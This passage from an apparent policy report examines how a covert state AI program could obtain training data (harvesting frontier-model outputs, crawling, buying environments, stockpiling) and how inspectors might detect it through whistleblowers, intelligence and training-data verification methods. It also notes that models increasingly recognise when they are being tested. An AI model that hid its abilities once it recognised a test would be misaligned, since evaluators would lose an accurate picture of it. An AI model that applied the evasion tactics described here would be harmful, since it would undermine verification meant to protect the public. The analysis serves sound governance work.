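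The teachers in that experiment were all Chinese models, so the result doesn't show that a program needs an American one. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared Claude with three Chinese teachers. They collected 8,100 successful solutions to the same command-line tasks from each teacher and used them to train copies of a 32-billion-parameter model. They tested the teachers and the trained copies on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

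| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 20.6% |

Claude performed best on the tasks, but its outputs were the worst for training a student model. It solved the tasks in an average of 3.8 steps and seldom looked at a file before changing it. DeepSeek's model averaged 7.3 steps and checked its surroundings more often, which gave its student a method to follow. When Yang and colleagues left the checking steps out of that student's training data, its score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. Another student, trained on only 2,500 failed attempts by DeepSeek's model, did slightly better than the one trained on Claude's successes.

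This comparison probably understates what Claude could add. Yang and colleagues used only tasks that all four teachers had solved. This made the comparison fair but excluded the hard problems that only Claude could solve, which are the ones a secret program would want a foreign model for.

*CyberForge* (2026) is more favourable to closed teachers. It compares students trained on outputs from GPT-5.4-mini, a closed model, with students trained on outputs from Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight one. On a computer-security test, the closed teacher's student scored 8 points higher at 31 billion parameters and 0.7 points higher at 12 billion. The smallest student did slightly better with the open teacher. GPT-5.4-mini also supplied about a third more accepted examples, which may explain some of its advantage. But if the closed teacher's advantage keeps growing with student size, experiments on small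 students underestimate how much harvesting could help a frontier program.

A strong open-weight teacher may still be enough for much of the work. *CLI-Universe* (2026) trained the same kind of student as Yang and colleagues on 6,000 solutions from the open-weight Kimi K2.6, and the student's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose to 33.4%. With the same number of solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it rose to 31.2%. Both scores are well above those in Yang's comparison, although the tasks were different. So the choice of tasks and the way the teacher works can matter more than whether the teacher is the best model available.

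### What a secret program could gain

Harvesting could help a secret program before anyone stopped it. A program that matched Alibaba's average rate and got 1,000 new tokens per exchange would collect 4 billion tokens in two and a half days. DeepSeek used about that many in R1's reasoning traces. A provider that took weeks to notice would be too late to protect much of its model's ability. Anthropic noticed the campaigns and disrupted them with bans, but Alibaba soon switched to other accounts.

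Detection is more damaging to a secret program than to a company. A company that is caught loses its accounts and some of its reputation, but detection could reveal a secret program's existence. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's requests to individual researchers and matched some of Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. A foreign company would also learn from the program's questions what it was working on. A cautious program might therefore harvest much less than Alibaba did, or rely on transcripts bought from resellers.

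The program would also be limited to models that foreign companies sell to the public. If developers kept their best models for internal use or for a few trusted customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos, harvesting could at most bring the program's model up to the level of the public ones. An agreement could require such restrictions for the most capable models. It could also require every provider to check customers' identities and share evidence of harvesting, so that a program banned by one company couldn't simply move to another.

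An agreement that closed foreign services would end the supply of new answers, but the program would keep the transcripts it had already collected. These might stay useful for a long time, since the agreement would also stop better models from appearing. If the agreement instead let existing services stay open without improving, the program could keep harvesting until its own model caught up. Either way, a state that expected an agreement would have a reason to collect as much as it could beforehand.

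The established state has less need to harvest foreign models' outputs. American companies own most of the models that others want to copy, so the US government could use those models directly. Chinese companies have strong models of their own, though slightly behind the best American ones, and, if Anthropic is right, a large stock of Claude's answers. Losing access to American models would probably slow them in fields where those models still lead. Xu expects only a temporary setback, because China could build its own industry for expert data.

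A latecomer has more to gain from each harvested answer but fewer people who know how to use it. Lambert notes that training on a strong model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse, and that fitting those outputs into a training program takes research. The latecomer can also get much of the benefit indirectly. If harvested answers helped train the Chinese models that anyone can download, a state that downloads one benefits from those answers without sending any requests to an American company. It would then need to harvest answers only for the skills in which open-weight models are still behind.

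Harvesting could shorten the last stretch for a program trying to match today's best models, especially in fields where answers are hard to check automatically. Without it, the program would probably be delayed by only months, because it could still use open-weight models as teachers, its own experts and reinforcement learning.

Harvesting would help much less with surpassing every existing model. As the program's model approached the foreign one, fewer tasks would remain that only the foreign model could solve, and the foreign model would become less useful as a judge. The program would then depend on its own experiments and on tasks whose answers can be graded reliably.

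## Whether acquiring data would expose the program

A secret program could get most of the data it needs, but other governments might notice. Investigators would then have to trace the acquisition to an organisation and show that the organisation used the data for forbidden training. Evidence that is good enough for one step is often too weak for the next.

In early 2026, for example, websites of all sizes began to receive large numbers of automated visits from internet addresses in Lanzhou, a Chinese manufacturing city. Some of the visits came through Singapore. Semafor's *Mysterious wave of bot traffic sweeps the web* (2026) reports that the two cities accounted for a fifth of the traffic to US government websites over three months. Many people noticed the visits, but experts were puzzled about why they came from Lanzhou. An internet address shows a visitor's location at best, not what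 the visitor does with the pages.

It is hard to show that data was acquired for a secret program, because lawful organisations want the same data. Suppose that 1,000 organisations download a large web collection in a year and one of them is a secret program, so each has a one in 1,000 chance of being the cheater. If investigators find that one has also made, say, unexplained purchases of power equipment, and these are ten times as common among cheaters as among lawful organisations, its chance rises to about one in 100. That might justify a closer look, but not accusing a government.

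### What each kind of data leaves behind

Ready-made collections of text and code leave the weakest trace. The hosting company can see which accounts or addresses requested the files and how much they took. But universities, search companies and AI developers all download these collections, and the text for a 10^24 FLOP run is only about 7 terabytes. Growing automated traffic also makes the host's records harder to interpret. The Centre for Humanitarian Data (2026), a United Nations body that publishes open data, reports that traffic from AI bots almost quadrupled in 2025, while all internet traffic grew by 19%, and that the Centre now has more difficulty telling how people use its data.

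A program that crawls the web itself contacts millions of sites. Any of them could notice the crawler, but each receives only a small share of its requests. Common Crawl's November 2026 crawl fetched an average of only 53 pages per host. Such visits are also easy to miss among other automated traffic. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate from Cloudflare, a company that protects millions of websites, that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June. The French company Thales puts the share at 53% and thinks bots overtook people in 2023. The estimates differ partly because no provider can observe the whole web.

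Much of this crawling already serves AI training. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* attributes 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 to training, up from 22% in spring 2025. This classification depends partly on what operators disclose, and Cloudflare puts crawlers whose operators provide no information in a separate "undeclared" class.

Buying from a data firm leaves much better evidence, including contracts, payments and long discussions of what the client wants. ARI (2025), an American policy group, points out that these firms help design the training data. This can give them substantial information about their clients' models and the abilities the clients are trying to improve. A supplier may therefore know who the buyer is and roughly what the data is for, which few other outsiders would know.

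A supplier may still see nothing odd in the order, because the market is clearly large enough for one more contract to look ordinary. According to Lawfare, the six leading Chinese AI developers reportedly spend more than $500 million a year with American data companies, and virtually no laws govern this trade. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that nobody has given a separate figure for training environments.

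Requests to a foreign model leave the clearest trace, because the provider receives their full text. In the harvesting cases of 2026, Anthropic could trace some requests to individual researchers. It would be harder to tell whether a request came from a secret state program or from a company trying to catch up with its rivals.

| Data | Main trace | Who could see it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
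| Ready-made text and code, open-weight models | Large downloads | Hosting companies | The purpose, since many lawful users download the same files |
| Newly crawled pages | Automated visits to many sites | Site owners, security companies | Who runs the crawler |
| Environments and expert work from foreign firms | Contracts, payments, instructions | Suppliers, banks | Whether the buyer's stated purpose is true |
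| Work by experts at home | Job advertisements, staff transfers | The experts, their colleagues | The purpose, which the experts may not know themselves |
| Answers from foreign models | Accounts, payments, full text of requests | The model's provider | Whether a company or a secret program is behind them |
| Records from domestic institutions | Government orders, file transfers | Officials, record keepers | The purpose, since governments collect records for many reasons |
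| Synthetic data made in-house | Use of the program's own chips | The program's staff | Outsiders see almost nothing |

The program can't do without bulk text, which leaves the weakest trace for inspectors to find. Foreign environments and harvested answers leave the best evidence, but the program could have its own engineers build the environments and use a downloaded model to generate the answers. Fear of exposure would therefore probably delay a cautious program by some months rather than stop it.

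### Data copied before the agreement

Governments would take months or years to negotiate an agreement, and a government that planned to cheat could use that time to legally copy whatever data it wanted. Inspectors who arrived later would have no download, purchase or request to detect.

The text in such a stockpile would fit on a few hard drives, and a state could afford to buy the tasks in advance. A tenth of what the six Chinese developers reportedly spend in a year would buy 25,000 tasks at $2,000 each. By the earlier estimate, that is more than three times as many as a thousand hidden H100s could use in a year.

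Some records of earlier acquisitions would survive. An agreement could require data firms and model providers to keep their sales records and access logs and show them to inspectors. Scher proposes a similar duty for organisations that might do forbidden research. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent by requiring states to declare relevant activities and give inspectors access to facility records. Inspectors could infer from old invoices what a state probably holds, but not whether anyone has taken a copy to a hidden site.

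A program that aims only to match existing models might never need to add to its stockpile. One that aims to surpass them will need harder tasks and better judges as its model improves, and it can't buy these in advance because nobody has made them yet. It could make them itself, but if it sought them abroad, it would leave new traces when such purchases were rarer.

### Lawful companies as cover

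An agreement like MIRI's draft would let AI companies keep serving existing models and do smaller, approved training runs, so they would still have good reasons to collect text, hire experts and buy training environments.

In an established state, a company can acquire data openly for a declared project, and the secret program then needs only a copy of it. This gives the program almost complete cover, because suppliers, banks and foreign model providers see only the lawful transaction. Inspectors would have to find the second copy or a person who knew about it, although they would know which companies to watch.

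The same purchase stands out more in a latecomer state, where few organisations have any use for it. If a country with hardly any AI industry bought 10,000 advanced coding environments, the supplier would probably wonder why. But this would expose the program only if someone watching for such purchases heard about it. Some latecomers would also have an innocent explanation for acquiring data, because many governments want a model in their national language. Germany, for example, gathered the text for Soofi S openly.

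An agreement would reduce this cover over time. Scher informally estimates that, if frontier AI research became a crime, worldwide effort on it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though Scher calls the figure speculative. If the number of lawful buyers of advanced environments fell in the same proportion, the 1,000 organisations in the earlier example would drop to between 10 and 100, and an unexplained buyer would be much easier to pick out. Web text would remain a poor signal, because search companies and academic researchers would still use it. A new purchase of advanced environments by a latecomer might therefore be the data trace most useful to inspectors.

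### What inspectors could use

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of finding covert projects. Both are already in use and need no new technology. The American financial regulator's whistleblower program, for example, pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests that an AI agreement could add anonymous reporting channels and offer asylum to informants and their families. Scher and colleagues include whistleblower protections in the MIRI draft, partly because people inside a secret project may fear what they are building.

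The chance that somebody comes forward depends heavily on how many people know. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted the contributors that developers credited for three well-known models. OpenAI listed 287 for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini. If each of n people has a probability p of reporting the program in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is

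1 − (1 − p)^n

If each participant who knows about the program has a 0.5% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance of exposure within a year is 76% with 287 such participants and 14% with 30. This calculation assumes that people decide independently whether to disclose the program. A government would also try to prevent disclosures by vetting and watching its staff.

Data work involves many people, but most of them would know too little to expose the program. A lawyer who writes marking guides for an unnamed client, for example, wouldn't know the program existed. AI models now also do much of the labelling, judging and building of environments, so a program can use chips in place of some workers. Baker and colleagues expect automation to weaken every detection method that relies on staff, though managers and data-centre workers would probably remain.

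Interviews can reveal a violation that nobody meant to disclose, for example when two people's accounts conflict. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at a facility. Scher adds that the CIA and the NSA require their own personnel to take polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable. The main weakness of interviews is that inspectors need to know whom to question, and in a latecomer state they may not.

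Inspectors could also search a suspected site. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections that the host can't refuse, but no state has ever requested one. Scher thinks a search for forbidden research could work because researchers benefit from recording their experiments. Those records would matter more than the training data, since inspectors could learn little about a drive's owner from finding web pages on it.

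Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the suspect's cooperation. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to monitor the other with its own technical means and prohibited interference with that monitoring. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. However, other governments can find such evidence hard to check, and the agency that collected it may be reluctant to reveal how.

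Financial intelligence would probably detect a program's hardware before its data, because a hidden cluster would probably cost more than a year's supply of training tasks for it, and public text is free. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest looking for purchases of chips, raw materials and data-centre components. Auditors could also check a known organisation's spending for discrepancies, but the organisation could forge its documents, and auditors can't examine an organisation nobody has identified.

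Agencies could track people as well as money. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI or chip development, and Scher's later estimate for AI research is in the tens of thousands. Tracking this group is more practical than tracking everyone who supplies data, few of whom would know anything about a secret program.

Publications expose some projects. According to TechRadar, a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that military researchers had trained systems on the outputs of American models. The International Atomic Energy Agency also reads scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. A program that banned its staff from publishing would avoid this kind of exposure.

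Data firms and model providers could fill some of the gaps by checking customers' identities and reporting suspicious requests, as banks already do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions a model from the research organisation RAND that recommends combining these checks with monitoring computation. Some suppliers could also afford to lose suspicious customers. People's Daily's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026) cites an American newspaper report that four major data firms work for Chinese developers, and that China provided only about 2% of one firm's revenue in the second quarter.

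The same article reports that Michael McCaul, a member of the US Congress, wants these firms to give up their Chinese customers or lose government contracts. This would deny China some data, but it would also remove sellers who could report what China was buying. If China built its own industry of data suppliers, its purchases would no longer pass through any American company. Governments that cared more about catching a cheater than slowing one down might prefer to let the trade continue and require sellers to report it.

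### Checking which data trained a model

An agreement could also restrict the data itself. Scher discusses reviewing the data that developers use on declared chips, limiting synthetic data, capping the share of computer code and keeping advanced training environments from spreading. To enforce the first three rules, inspectors would need to know which data trained a model, because a developer could show them one collection and train on another.

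Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a method for checking this, which starts before training does:

1. The developer computes a hash of every document, meaning a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. It combines the hashes into one number, called a seed, which determines the model's random starting parameters and the order in which it will read the documents.
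2. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters.
3. The developer gives inspectors the data, the training code and the checkpoints. They recompute the seed and confirm that the starting parameters and the reading order follow from it.
4. The inspectors take a sample of the documents from each stretch of training and test whether the next checkpoint has memorised them.
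5. They look for unusually large changes between checkpoints, repeat the training for any suspicious stretch, and compare their result with the developer's checkpoint.

The seed prevents a developer from inventing a false collection afterwards. Replacing even one document would change the whole reading order, and the new order wouldn't match the checkpoints.

The memorisation test works because a model predicts a document slightly better just after training on it and then gradually forgets it. Choi and colleagues measure this with a simple difference:

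memorisation = average error on unseen documents − error on this document

Suppose the average error on unseen documents is 3.20 at two successive checkpoints, while the error on one document falls from 3.18 to 3.05. That document's memorisation score, which is the average error minus its own, rises from 0.02 to 0.15. This suggests that the model was trained on the document between the two checkpoints. One document is weak evidence, but inspectors can run the same test on thousands.

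Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They also examined published checkpoints from models with up to a billion parameters, and the effect was clearer in the larger ones. The tests detected false histories made by joining two training runs or by inventing the checkpoints in between. They also detected when a developer had claimed to use data that it had left out.

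Testing 1% of the documents took 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any retraining. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the largest that MIRI's draft would allow, that is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about nine days on 16 H100s.

Undeclared extra data is a bigger problem because inspectors can't test whether a model has memorised documents they have never seen, so they have to rely on retraining. In the experiments, retraining revealed additions to a single stretch of training, even when the extra data was code that made up only 5% of that stretch. But inspectors have to choose the right stretch to retrain, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss small additions.

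The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning. The model produces its own data during training, so nobody can specify that data in advance. This is a serious gap because modern models learn so much this way.

Companies would also object to handing over their data and models. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that developing such a facility would take one to six years. They also doubt whether inspectors can ever be sure that only one training history could have produced a given model.

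### What later methods add

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that catches added data. Software records a short fingerprint of the model and the data at every update. Each record also depends on the one before it, so nobody can change an old record without breaking the chain. The software then replays a random sample of updates to check that the declared data produced them.

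Replaying even a small sample of updates makes large violations risky. If the software replays 1% of updates, replay alone has a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100 false updates and a 99% chance of catching at least one of 500. In tests, the full system almost always detected added, removed or replaced data in amounts large enough to corrupt a model's behaviour. It made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory.

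Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For 10^24 FLOP, the Chinchilla rule gives a model with 91 billion parameters, about 45 times as many as the largest they tested. They designed the practical version mainly for researchers who want others to trust their results. Its security depends on a protected program that runs on the developer's own computers, and they assume the developer can't forge its behaviour. A government would have far more resources to attack that program than a researcher would.

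Cryptographic proofs would let a developer show that it followed a rule without revealing its data, but they are still very slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove one update of a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, one update of a 91-billion-parameter model would take about two and a half hours, and a training run has many thousands of updates. Researchers disagree about how much faster the proofs can get. Liu and Sharma also cite a June 2026 paper whose title says that such verification "is possible" for frontier training.

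Proofs may become practical sooner for small modifications to existing models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls this kind of fine-tuning the natural starting point, because the developer trains a small add-on and leaves the large model unchanged. Proofs that cover only fine-tuning would still be useful, since MIRI's draft has a separate limit for further training of older models. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs that a developer used approved data and kept to set quotas. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system in which the developer first commits to a dataset and a model, and auditors can later request calculations on the hidden data, such as what share of it is code.

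Some of these guarantees are weaker than they look. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined several certification schemes with formal security proofs. Most either assumed the developer's data or model could be trusted, or didn't specify when the developer would learn which data the auditors would use for their tests. A dishonest developer could exploit either weakness. The paper recommends making developers commit to their data and model before they see the test, though even then the result applies only to the data the auditors tested.

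Other proposals build the check into the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a sealed processor that sits beside each AI chip, records hashes of the training data and erases its secrets if anyone breaks into it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a declared cluster. It adds that preventing the use of undeclared chips is "fully outside of the scope of this work".

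The other methods can't show what data a state is using on chips that nobody has found either, however good they become. An undeclared cluster has no sealed processors, and its owner gives inspectors no checkpoints or proofs.

Inspections of declared clusters could still make cheating harder. Scher points out that a violator with a small hidden cluster would want to use large declared clusters for its most demanding runs. If inspectors review the data and methods on those clusters, the violator has to do all its forbidden training on its hidden chips, which leaves the program with less computing power.

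### Limits on synthetic data and code

Scher suggests that an agreement could limit the amount of synthetic data, the models allowed to generate it or the subjects it covers, and that inspectors could look for it with software that detects AI-written text.

Synthetic text is hard to define. A developer may translate a web page, correct its grammar or have a model rewrite it completely, and recent web pages contain plenty of chatbot text that no developer put there. Detectors also make mistakes. One that wrongly flagged 1% of human writing would flag 18 billion tokens in a collection of 1.8 trillion, more than four times as much text as all of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. Inspectors could probably enforce a rule against mostly synthetic collections, but they would struggle to find a small, valuable set of solutions.

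The proposed limit on code is instead meant to keep lawful developers from building models that could automate forbidden research. Scher suggests capping code at perhaps 5% of a new model's training tokens, and also requiring the finished model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research ability. A secret program could ignore the limit when training on its own chips, but it would have fewer strong new models to download or steal.

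A percentage limits code less than it might seem to:

| Training text | Code allowed at 5% | Share of The Stack v2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 trillion tokens | 90 billion tokens | 10% |
| 15 trillion tokens | 750 billion tokens | 83% |

A developer that trained on more text could therefore use most of the largest standard collection of public code. A fixed cap on the number of tokens would be stricter.

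Either kind of cap would do little to limit post-training, where about 10,000 traces can greatly improve a model's coding. An agreement would therefore have to rely heavily on the threshold on test scores, but Scher concedes that nobody can yet put a reliable upper limit on what a model can do. Models are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them. Neither a cap nor the threshold would affect the capable coding models that people have already downloaded.

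### Keeping training environments from spreading

Restrictions on advanced training environments could limit a hidden program's supply even if no one had found its chips. Scher cites as a precedent the American Atomic Energy Act, which treats nuclear weapon design information as secret by default. Environments may be somewhat easier to protect than new algorithms, because a researcher can often explain an algorithm in a few sentences but would find it harder to memorize 10,000 working environments.

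Keeping specialised data secret would require better security than most companies have. Scher doubts that corporate security could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* discusses the 2026 breach at Mercor and describes the American lead in specialised data as "rapidly vanishing". One successful attack on a firm like Mercor could expose the work of many experts at once.

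This rule would constrain a latecomer more than an established state, especially in office work. But governments would have to restrict the environments well before an agreement took effect, because inspectors couldn't recover copies that companies had already sold or lost.
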